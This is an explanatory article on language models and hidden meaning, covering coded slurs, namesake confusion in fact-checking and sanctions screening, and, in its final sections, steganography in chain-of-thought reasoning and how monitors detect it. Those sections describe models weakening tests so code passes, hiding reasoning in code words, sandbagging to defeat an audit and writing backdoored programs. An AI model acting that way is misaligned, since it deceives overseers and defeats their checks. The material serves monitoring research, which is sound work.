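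Asking a model to reason step by step can make it worse at detecting coded language. When Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its recall across the whole test fell from 43.6% to 37.2%. One post appears to describe a building sheltered from the wind, but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". Prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the sentence was an ordinary description with no offensive sound-alikes, and classified it as harmless. Reasoning itself may not be the problem, since the two highest F1 scores came from o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which both reason before they answer. But if a model has already taken a post literally, it can use the extra steps to justify that reading.

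The researchers got better results from a simpler remedy, which was to add a pinyin transcription of each post. Pinyin spells Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, so the transcription made it easier for GPT-4o to compare the sounds of words, as a Chinese reader would. Its F1 score rose from 0.597 to 0.651.

The type of substitution mattered too. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had an F1 of 0.832 when writers replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, but only 0.528 when they used other Chinese characters. Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, whereas other Chinese characters can form a sentence that looks innocent, such as one about a building.

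### Tests made from known codes

Researchers usually find coded posts for testing models by starting with codes that somebody has already exposed. Kruk and colleagues searched for terms from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, who had gathered them from academic papers, news coverage and public wikis. Firoozfar and colleagues used seed terms from earlier studies for part of their sample. The review study began with 23 examples from social media and the news, then searched for more reviews containing the same expressions. A code that resembles nothing on such a list is unlikely to get into the test, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how many such codes a model would miss.

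Searching for known codes also makes them look more common than they are. In one part of the review study, the researchers read all 5,391 restaurant reviews in a collection, without first searching for particular terms, and found coded language in 19 (0.35%). If coded posts were equally rare on a social platform and GPT-5.4 performed as it did with the taxonomy, it would flag about 1,000 of every 10,000 posts, and only about 27 of these would be coded. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their method for initial screening, not automatic enforcement.

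The annotators also have to know the codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that they were outsiders to nearly all of the groups they studied, and that members have little reason to help because exposure makes a dog whistle less useful. The two annotators of the Chinese reviews agreed almost perfectly on which ones were coded, but two people who don't know a code will also agree that it isn't there. If a model recognises a code that both annotators missed, the test counts the correct answer as a false alarm. De Kock and colleagues had only one expert for each forum, so nobody else could catch that expert's mistakes across the full list of words.

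A model's training data may also include published codes and their explanations. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of its answers about dog whistles from formal politics, which journalists and academics often discuss, but in only 29.4% of its answers about dog whistles from informal online speech. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose particular dog whistles. If so, its score would overestimate how well it could interpret new ones.

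Yet training data can also contain too little of this language. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data to stop models from producing it, which may leave the models less able to understand it. They suggest using separate models to generate text and to monitor extremist content. Further training on posts from the two forums generally made an older model, XLM-T, better at judging how radical English texts were, even though most of those texts came from other movements.

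To separate understanding from memory, Mendelsohn and colleagues propose controlling whether a model's training data includes texts that explicitly expose a dog whistle. This would be expensive with a large model. Carpenter and colleagues ruled out memory more cheaply by replacing opioid slang with Pokémon names. No model could have memorised those meanings, so the models that decoded them presumably relied on context.

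## What happens when one name belongs to two people or companies?

A shared name can mislead a reader even when nobody is hiding anything. Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley: a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. When two researchers asked Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta language model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it combined the swimmer's date of birth with the coach's date of death. Anyone who trusted the biography would conclude that the swimmer had died in his thirties.

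Each date is correct for someone called Dick Hanley, so a fact-checker who looked up the dates separately would find no mistake. Chiang and Lee show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) that fact-checking software can fail in this way.

### One claim at a time

Long texts usually mix true and false statements, so fact-checking software often splits a text into short claims, each with a single piece of information. It then compares every claim with a source such as Wikipedia. FActScore, a widely used measure, is the share of claims that the source supports:

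FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

Here y is the text, A is the list of claims in it, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source. The sum runs over every claim a, and the bracketed term is 1 if the source supports a and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley contains ten claims, six true of the swimmer and four true of the coach. Wikipedia supports all ten, so the FActScore is 100%, the same as the real biography's. The software has checked that a Dick Hanley died in 1970, but not that he was the one described in the rest of the biography.

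Chiang and Lee propose a stricter measure, D-FActScore, which works in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, as before.
2. Group together the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the real person who best fits each group.
4. Check the claims in each group against that person's page only.

The formula changes accordingly:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[a is supported by Cᵢ]

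The inner sum runs over the claims in group i, and Cᵢ is the page about the person who best fits that group. Nothing in the invented biography suggests there are two men, so all ten claims belong to one group. The swimmer fits that group best, and his page supports six of the ten, so the score is 60%. If the biography had introduced the coach as a second Dick Hanley, the claims would have formed two groups and the score would have been 100%.

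### Five hundred shared names

Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge people who share a name. They randomly chose 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same title. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, search software retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography from them and cite them. The passages came with their page titles, some of which included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

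Three annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 16.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.7 for Tulu. ChatGPT's gap was only 6.2 points, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person in the passages. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied sentences accurately from the passages but was bad at distinguishing the people they described.

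Citations don't solve the problem, since every sentence in a merged biography can cite a page that supports it. Automating the stricter measure doesn't fully solve it. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT replaced the annotators on the same biographies, Llama's measured gap was 8.9 points instead of 16.4, so the automated checker apparently missed many of the merged facts.

These models are now very old, and current ones would probably do much better with the same passages. Newer research tests different things but suggests that the underlying difficulty remains. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) extends an earlier test about scientists with 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate. The researchers also ask the model about each candidate separately, to distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that has them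 and still chooses the wrong candidate.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right people, and recognised even the less famous people in the study. This helps when somebody makes a typing error, but if a private citizen's real name is one letter away from a politician's, the same tendency could lead a model to attribute the politician's history to the citizen.

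### Adding just enough detail

D-FActScore needs the whole text to group the claims. Another approach is to rewrite each claim so that it identifies its subject without the rest of the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A language model wrote that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, but the medalist was a race walker with the same name. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" therefore makes the false claim look true, while "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" lets a fact-checker see that someone else won the medal.

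Too much detail causes a different problem. If the claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and her club, a newspaper report that confirms the main point may not mention either, and the software may then reject a true claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria for a good rewrite, which they call a molecular fact:

- **Decontextuality:** the claim must mean the same on its own as it did in the original text.
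- **Minimality:** among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

If "the rugby player Jason Martin" is enough to identify him, it is better than "the former North Queensland Cowboys player Jason Martin", because more documents will mention that he played rugby than will name that club.

The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo for these rewrites, in two steps. The model first identified the claim's subject and used its own knowledge to check whether several people or things shared that name. If so, it chose a kind of detail that would separate them, such as a profession or year of birth. It then rewrote the claim with that detail, taken from the original text. "Charles Osgood" needed such a detail, unlike "Julius Robert Oppenheimer".

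Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies, counting a verdict as correct only if it was based on a page about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original claims and 74.7% for the molecular facts. A simpler instruction to make each claim stand alone did slightly better, at 76.2%, but added more unnecessary detail. In a sample of 25 claims for each method, the researchers judged 13 of the molecular facts (52%) to be minimal, compared with four of the simpler rewrites (16%), though the sample is too small for these percentages to be precise.

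The result for false claims is less encouraging. The software rejected only 22.4% of the unsupported claims in their original form and 38.8% after the molecular rewrite. The molecular rewrite gave the best result of any method tested, but the software still missed more than 60% of the claims that a fact-checker most needs to catch.

The first step also depends on the model detecting that a name is ambiguous. That is reasonable to expect for people with Wikipedia pages, but if one of two people called Ann Jansson were an accountant with no public profile, the model might add nothing.

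### True on one reading

Like a name, a whole sentence can be ambiguous, with one true reading and one false one. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for such sentences among 200 political claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had already examined.

Their method relies on paraphrases, because a paraphrase of a sentence with two meanings will often keep only one of them. The researchers had a language model paraphrase each claim five times. A second, smaller model judged whether each paraphrase followed from the claim, contradicted it, or did neither, and it could give more than one of these verdicts. If it did so for any paraphrase, the software flagged the claim as ambiguous.

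One claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long first-degree murderers must serve before they can apply for parole. In one paraphrase, murderers there serve some of the longest terms. The smaller model gave all three verdicts, because "dead last" could mean the shortest time or the longest, depending on whether the speaker thinks longer or shorter terms are better. PolitiFact had rated the claim true without mentioning the ambiguity.

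The method flagged 88.8% of the claims that PolitiFact had criticised for ambiguity, but only 12.4% of the flagged claims were in that group. A fact-checker would have to read about eight flagged claims to find one that PolitiFact had criticised. Liu and colleagues also found many real ambiguities that PolitiFact hadn't mentioned, like the one about Rhode Island, so the true precision is higher than 12.4%. They don't say how many, so it's unclear how much higher.

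None of this shows why a politician chose the words. Someone who wants to mislead voters and still have a defence might phrase a claim ambiguously, but people also often do this by accident, and the sentence can be identical in both cases.

### Mistaken identity in AI search

As in Chiang and Lee's experiment, AI search products retrieve web pages about a name and summarise them. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

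James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint, which he amended in October. Keene alleges that Google stated in AI Overviews that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. He also alleges that when someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". He hasn't proved these allegations, and Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

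A shared name may have caused these errors, but neither case proves it. Software can also confuse two people because they appear in the same story, or connect a company with a scam because one article mentions both. To confirm a suspected Dick Hanley error, someone would need to find the other person and show that the false details are true of them. The cause affects the remedy, because adding a profession or date of birth to each claim helps separate namesakes but does little when the software has confused two people with different names.

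### Merging and splitting

Banks, credit agencies and border officials face a harder version of the same problem, because they often have to decide quickly whether a customer or traveller is the person on a list. They can mistakenly merge two people who share a name, or split one person into two because the records spell the name differently. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) calls the first source of difficulty mention ambiguity and the second mention variability, and examines whether models represent these differences internally.

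*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes software that extracts facts from a language model and sorts them by entity. Human evaluators agreed that the software was right to separate two entities called "Brother Jack" and to treat "MBTA" and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" as one. But they found that it had wrongly merged GSettings and dconf, two separate pieces of Linux software that work together and can appear in the same sentences.

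### The watch list with two spellings

In 2011, Russia's security service warned the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, might have become an extremist. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment, but an alert on his travel remained in a customs database. That October, officials added a second alert so that border officers would detain him for further examination, but entered his surname as "Tsarnayev" and his year of birth as 1987 instead of 1986.

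Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012 and returned in July. According to Good Morning America, the correctly spelled alert had expired by then, leaving only the misspelled one, and officers didn't take him aside. On 15 April 2013, he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. In 2014, the House Homeland Security Committee called it "disturbing that such a detailed lookout could be missed", and suggested that the software might not have matched the record to him.

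Both spellings are reasonable ways to write the Russian name in Latin letters, since some systems use "ye" where others use "e", so it is slightly unfair to call the second one a mistake. A list that stores only one spelling will miss people whose passports have another. In May 2013, the month after the bombing, the customs agency finished introducing software that standardises variant spellings of Russian names.

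The second alert also told officers to detain Tsarnaev whether or not they thought the match was exact. This instruction was a sensible precaution against this kind of error, but officers could follow it only after the software found the record.

Correct spelling might not have changed anything. When Tsarnaev left the country, the correctly spelled alert reached a customs officer on the FBI's task force in Boston, but airport staff apparently never reviewed his record. Questioning him in July might not have uncovered a plot either. The case is good evidence that a one-letter difference can keep a warning from being matched to the person it describes, but much weaker evidence that the misspelling allowed the bombing. There is no sign that Tsarnaev exploited the error, which officials made in a database he couldn't see.

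### A terrorist alert at the car dealership

According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, a dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car in February 2011 after TransUnion, one of the largest American credit agencies, incorrectly flagged him on a credit report as a match on a government list of terrorists. When he asked for his file, TransUnion sent two letters, one of which told him about the match but not how to remove it.

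According to the court's opinion, reproduced in vLex's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, TransUnion's software compared a customer's first and last names with those on a list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. If both names matched, the software put an alert on the customer's credit report. It used no other information, not even a date of birth.

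A hypothetical example shows why matching names alone works so badly. Suppose 300 Americans share a first and last name with a drug trafficker on the list, and the trafficker never applies for credit in the United States. Every alert for that name will be false, however accurately the software compares the letters. Now suppose the software also requires dates of birth to match, and the 300 people's birthdays are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 days. The chance that any of them shares the trafficker's date of birth is about 1 in 60, so the false alerts for that name would almost certainly disappear.

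But if the list had the wrong birth year for the trafficker, as the second alert did for Tsarnaev, a strict comparison of dates would reject the trafficker too. Extra information therefore reduces false matches but can cause more misses. Software can reduce that risk by treating a different date of birth as evidence against a match rather than proof.

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The class included 8,185 people whose files contained an alert, but TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to third parties, according to a plain-language summary of the case. The justices ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog. This excluded the other 6,332 people, who had the same kind of false alert in their files,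 because no business had seen it.

The Court decided who could sue and did not address how accurate a name match has to be. The facts still show how a filter can harm people through a coincidence. TransUnion's own design was enough to harm Ramirez, without anyone impersonating him or planting false information about him.

### Comparing the letters

Most screening software allows for differences in spelling through fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of characters are. One standard method counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character:

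similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits / length of the longer string)

"Tsarnaev" becomes "Tsarnayev" with one added letter. One edit across the nine letters of the longer spelling gives a similarity score of about 89 out of 100, so software would match the two surnames if it required a score of 85 but not if it required 90.

Company names are more difficult, because an abbreviation can change many characters without changing the company. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) uses the fictitious example of ABC International Ltd. By the formula above, "A&C International LLC", a different company, has a similarity of about 82, while "ABC Int'l Limited", the same company, has a similarity of only about 41. With a threshold of 80, the software would wrongly stop A&C International LLC and miss ABC Int'l Limited. Replacing common abbreviations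 with full words before the comparison would fix the second error.

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models could do better. They made 2,756 comparisons by pairing each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with four strings: an identical copy, an unrelated name or address, a slightly different version that should match, and a similar one that should not. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the last two.

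The researchers gave the comparisons to eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, including Claude and Llama. Each model scored how likely two strings were to match, from 0 to 100. Averaged across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models found as many true matches and cut false positives by 80%.

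That comparison was a fairly demanding test of the models, because the researchers had already expanded abbreviations for the fuzzy method and allowed a choice among several formulas. The models' advantage in finding true matches was about 40% over the average fuzzy method on unprepared text. Much of this advantage evidently came from recognising abbreviations like "Ltd", which a simple list can also do. The reduction in false positives was about the same in both comparisons.

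The language models were far slower than the fuzzy methods. The larger models took an average of 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, more than 10,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods, which took about 0.007 seconds. At that speed, a larger model would need about 75 minutes to compare one customer with 10,000 listed names, one after another.

Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest a cascade, in which the software uses the slow model only when the fast methods are unsure:

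1. If two strings are identical, it returns a score of 100.
2. Otherwise, it calculates a fuzzy score. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
3. It sends everything in between to a language model.

The cascade took 45% less time than using a language model for every comparison, and was just as accurate. It would probably save a larger share of time in a real bank, where most customers' names look nothing like most names on a list.

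### What the comparison leaves out

GPT-4o generated the near matches to look like plausible variations. The researchers reviewed them, but real records contain stranger errors. Half of the comparisons were true matches by design, whereas a bank's customers almost never appear on a sanctions list. The same error rates would therefore give much lower precision for a bank, although a 92% reduction in false positives would still save a lot of work.

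The test also covered only ten countries, all with main languages that use the Latin alphabet, and included no personal names. Allen and Hatfield left personal names out because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic spellings of them, which they considered a separate problem. They note that the most common languages on the lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well a language model would have handled "Tsarnayev".

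It is even less relevant to Ramirez, whose first and last names were the same as those on the list. The cascade's first step gives identical strings a score of 100 without using a language model. No comparison of spellings can separate two people whose names are spelled the same way, so the software needs other information about them.

### Which Stephen?

OpenSanctions maintains a database of sanctioned people and politicians. Its *How LLMs are changing screening*, published in May 2026, explains how the company tries to decide whether two records describe the same person. Language models let it use biographical details of the kind people give in conversation. Someone who is asked which Stephen they mean will probably say where he went to school rather than give his tax number.

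Conventional software first finds pairs of records that might match. One language model, acting as an analyst, then proposes a decision, and another, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust it. If the two models disagree, a person decides. The instructions include notes on particular lists, such as a warning not to merge the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA.

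In one case, two records from the same source described deputy members of Austrian municipal councils, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. Conventional software scored their similarity at 0.97 out of 1, but the language model kept them apart because Schlins and Schruns are different villages. In another case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of Chinese politicians with the same name, month of birth and ethnicity. The reviewer flagged that one record listed a representative of Ningxia and the other a representative of Gansu, so the pair went to a person.

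The models also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Some had trouble recognising that a minister of defence could later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. OpenSanctions describes individual cases but doesn't publish error rates, so its account shows that the approach can work, but not how often.

Dishonest people can also manipulate biographical details. A sanctioned official can't easily change the date of birth in a government's records, but might be able to influence a biography. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires. It expects that someone will eventually publish a biography on a government website with text meant to steer a language model's decision, though it doesn't report having found one. Its main defences are to prefer official sources and to keep a link to the source of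 each fact, so a reviewer can see what the decision relied on.

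## Can AI systems hide meaning in ordinary words of their own?

People chose all the code words described so far, but language models now write a great deal of text themselves. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing, called its chain of thought, can include plans, calculations and abandoned ideas. Developers monitor it, usually with another language model, to check whether the reasoning model is about to do something it shouldn't.

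Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the model secretly weakens the tests instead. Someone who checked only the result would see a passing program. The model's reasoning can reveal more. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models often state their plans openly in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, during coding tasks, and found that this could be far more effective than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

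Models write their reasoning down partly because they have to. Most are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only as written text. If a task takes a long series of steps, the model must therefore write some of them down, much as most people need paper for long division. Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a task is hard enough, some of the information the model uses has to appear in its written reasoning.

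A person may not understand what an AI model writes, even when it uses ordinary words. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings from the usual ones, which would defeat most monitoring. They don't expect this by default, because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words as people do.

If a model wrote "I'll look in the garden first", using "garden" to mean a file containing the answers to a test, a monitor would find the sentence odd at most. Unlike Velvalee Dickinson, the model would be writing to itself, so it wouldn't have to explain the code to anyone. If it had learned the code in training, it would know the code at the start of each new task.

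### The odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, sometimes uses ordinary words in its reasoning in ways that readers can't easily explain. Schoen and colleagues (2025) published examples. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce one in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and consider it unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at coded reasoning.

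The harmless explanation starts with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o3 to reason. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, receives rewards, usually for correct answers, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it wrote in successful attempts. Suppose the word "harbour" happens to appear in slightly more of the successful attempts than the failed ones. Training will then make "harbour" more likely along with the steps that solved the problem, and after many rounds it could become a verbal tic. Nothing would correct the tic if the rewards depended only on the answers. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on such rewards drifted away from legible English.

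A model might also develop these words as a convenient shorthand rather than to deceive anyone, much as two colleagues might talk about "the Tuesday thing". The worrying explanation is that the model uses them because a monitor won't understand them.

An experimenter could partly separate these explanations by deleting the odd words and letting the model continue. Its answers should get worse if the words are a shorthand or a code, but not if they are a tic. This test can't distinguish a shorthand from a code, because they differ only in why the model uses the words. That distinction is less urgent for monitoring, since either one would put useful information in the reasoning that the monitor can't read.

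### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent. Unlike encryption, which conceals only what a message says, it also conceals that there is anything to decipher. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the standard example. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will intervene if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in letters he will deliver.

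Simmons's solution used the extra digits that let a recipient verify who wrote a message. As he later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can use some of these digits to carry a secret, though this weakens verification. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the secret channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden knows how often each possible message occurs in innocent letters, and has to decide whether a letter came from that distribution or from the distribution of letters with hidden content. Cachin measured the security of a code by the relative entropy between the two:

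D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The sum runs over every possible message x. P_C(x) is the probability of x in innocent letters, and P_S(x) is its probability in letters with hidden content. If the two distributions are identical, D is 0 and no statistical test can tell them apart. Detection gets easier as D increases.

Suppose a prisoner signs letters with either "Love" or "Regards", and agrees with his accomplice that "Love" means tonight and "Regards" means tomorrow. Both nights are equally likely. If he normally signs "Love" in 90% of his letters, the code lowers that to 50%, and the calculation is:

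D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A warden who read enough letters would notice the change. But if the prisoner had always used the two endings equally often, the code would not change their frequencies, and D would be 0. The code would then be perfect in Cachin's sense, and the warden would have no statistical evidence of it even after reading every letter.

### Why this definition doesn't work for reasoning

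To apply Cachin's test to o3, a developer would need to know what o3's innocent reasoning looks like. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular, because nobody can collect a sample of innocent reasoning without first identifying which reasoning contains a code. A sample from another model doesn't solve the problem, since normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training methods, and a word that is rare in one model's reasoning might be common and harmless in another's.

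Even a certified sample wouldn't expose a perfect code, and cryptographers have shown that such codes are possible in practice. A language model can phrase almost any sentence in many acceptable ways, and it can hide information in which one it chooses.

Researchers have often used another language model to judge whether a model's reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This is a reasonable way to find clumsy codes, but it treats oddness as evidence of hidden content. The monitor might therefore flag an odd but meaningless verbal tic, such as "harbour", and miss a code word that looks normal, such as "garden".

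### Two readers and one message

Anwar and colleagues look for hidden information by examining what readers do with a message rather than its wording. If some reasoning contains a useful secret, a reader who knows the code should be able to use that reasoning to do something that an equally capable reader without the code can't.

They call the reader who may know the code the receiver, and the comparison reader the sentinel. When the concern is a model's written reasoning, the model itself is the receiver, because it reads its own notes. The sentinel is a trusted model with similar abilities but no knowledge of any code. An auditor compares them as follows:

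1. Save a piece of the model's reasoning.
2. Choose a task with known correct answers on which the reasoning might help, such as solving the original problem or identifying a hidden flaw in a program.
3. Have the receiver attempt the task without the reasoning, then with it.
4. Have the sentinel do the same, with the same instructions.
5. Compare how much each one improved.

In the experiments, both models had to answer immediately, so that neither could make up for missing information by reasoning at length. The auditor repeats the comparison over many problems and averages the results.

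If Z is the reasoning, each reader's gain is:

gain from Z = score with Z − score without Z

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, and the normalised gap divides this difference by the receiver's gain:

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap / receiver's gain

Suppose the receiver answers 50% of the questions correctly without the reasoning and 80% with it, while the sentinel improves only from 50% to 56%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel gains 6, so the gap is 24 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 24/30, or 0.8, so four fifths of the receiver's benefit was unavailable to the sentinel.

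Subtracting each reader's score without Z removes any advantage one reader had before seeing the reasoning. If the sentinel had started at 60% and reached 66%, its gain would still be 6 points.

Anwar and colleagues base this on usable information, which is information that a particular reader can use. A letter in French contains plenty of information, but a reader who knows only English can't use it. Formally, each gain compares the best scores that readers of a given kind could achieve, which the researchers estimate by prompting a model.

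The method doesn't require anyone to decode the message or to know what innocent reasoning looks like, and it can in principle detect a code that leaves no statistical trace. It also gives more weight to hidden information that matters, so one hidden bit that reveals a correct answer can produce a larger gap than a page of hidden trivia, which might produce none.

### Sun for heads, Moon for tails

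To check that the gap behaves as it should, Anwar and colleagues built codes of known strength. The experiment closest to human code words used a simple task in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips and outputs which side ends up on top. The researchers trained three versions of a model. The first reasoned in plain words, and the second learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could write either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails.

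Each version then served as receiver or sentinel:

| Code words the receiver knows | Code words the sentinel knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

The sentinel was missing two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gap was much larger in the second. A sentinel that has the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" can decode part of the reasoning and may be able to infer the rest. The number of unknown words is therefore a poor measure of how much a reader is missing.

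Giving a sentinel more time to think also helped. The researchers prolonged its reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait", and the longer it reasoned, the more often it figured out that "Sun" meant heads, which narrowed the gap. This code was easy to break because a coin has only two sides and the sentinel knew the task was about coins. A private word for one file among thousands would be much harder to work out.

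In another experiment, the researchers themselves enciphered the reasoning with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The receiver always saw the plain text, while the sentinel saw a version with a varying share of the words enciphered. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them.

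Rot13 leaves digits readable, so the researchers could show how much the choice of task matters. They inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning. When the task was to answer the original questions, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough, and an auditor who ran only that test would have concluded that nothing was hidden. But the gap rose sharply as more words were enciphered when the task was to tell whether the reasoning contained such a remark.

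The most realistic code came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that the researchers trained on up to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model then had to write programs with a backdoor, a hidden flaw activated by a secret input, and the auditing task was to recover that input from the model's reasoning. More training produced a larger gap with every sentinel tested. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Models may be better at decoding the codes of related models, or GPT-5 may have had stricter safeguards that made it more likely to refuse the task.

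### A code that everyone can read

The gap can also show that a suspicious pattern isn't secret. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise each loan application and then decide it from that summary. In the training data, English applicants were always refused a loan and Welsh applicants always received one. The researchers penalised any explicit mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones.

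The model learned to convey its decisions through the tone of the summaries. An untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries just as accurately, about 88% of the time. A monitor searching for the word "English" would have missed the discrimination, but any capable reader who asked which applicants the summaries favoured could have detected it.

This may not last if training continues. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), whose experiment inspired the loan task, found that after much more training their model moved from a public code to a private one, which gave it an advantage over an untrained model.

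### The need for a fair sentinel

A gap between the receiver's gain and the sentinel's can reflect a difference in ability rather than hidden meaning. In the worked example, the receiver gained 30 points and the sentinel gained 6. The same figures could also arise if the reasoning were in plain English but used algebra that the sentinel couldn't follow.

A poor match between sentinel and receiver can also conceal a code. In the Rot13 experiment, a smaller sentinel sometimes gained more from lightly enciphered reasoning than the receiver did, because its much lower starting score left more room to improve. The gap was then negative even though some of the words were in cipher. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. If a gap persists with very capable ones, a code becomes a more likely explanation than a weak sentinel.

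This would be hard to arrange for o3. The ideal sentinel would be as capable as o3 but without the training that may have produced o3's odd words, and that training is also what made o3 so capable. An earlier version of the model might not be able to follow the reasoning, while another company's model might have different habits and skills. A newer model might be capable enough, but if its developers trained it on text from o3, it might also have learned some of the same vocabulary.

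Even with a good match, a model could defeat the test by deliberately doing badly when given its own reasoning, which would shrink its apparent gain. It would have to do this carefully, because ignoring the reasoning altogether would look suspicious. The test can also miss information that becomes useful only after the audit ends.

Anwar and colleagues describe a different comparison that Anthropic has used. Anthropic's researchers have one model paraphrase another's reasoning, then train one copy of the original base model on the reasoning as written and another copy on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

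Wartime censors also reworded messages. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word evidently mattered to the recipient, which is a good reason to suspect a code.

Paraphrasing is less conclusive with a language model. Some codes survive it, and the base model might never learn to use a code that was in the original text. The paraphraser might also drop a step in the argument, which would make the original look better even if it contained no code. Anwar and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have published tests for coded reasoning of this kind.

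### Built in the laboratory, or found in use

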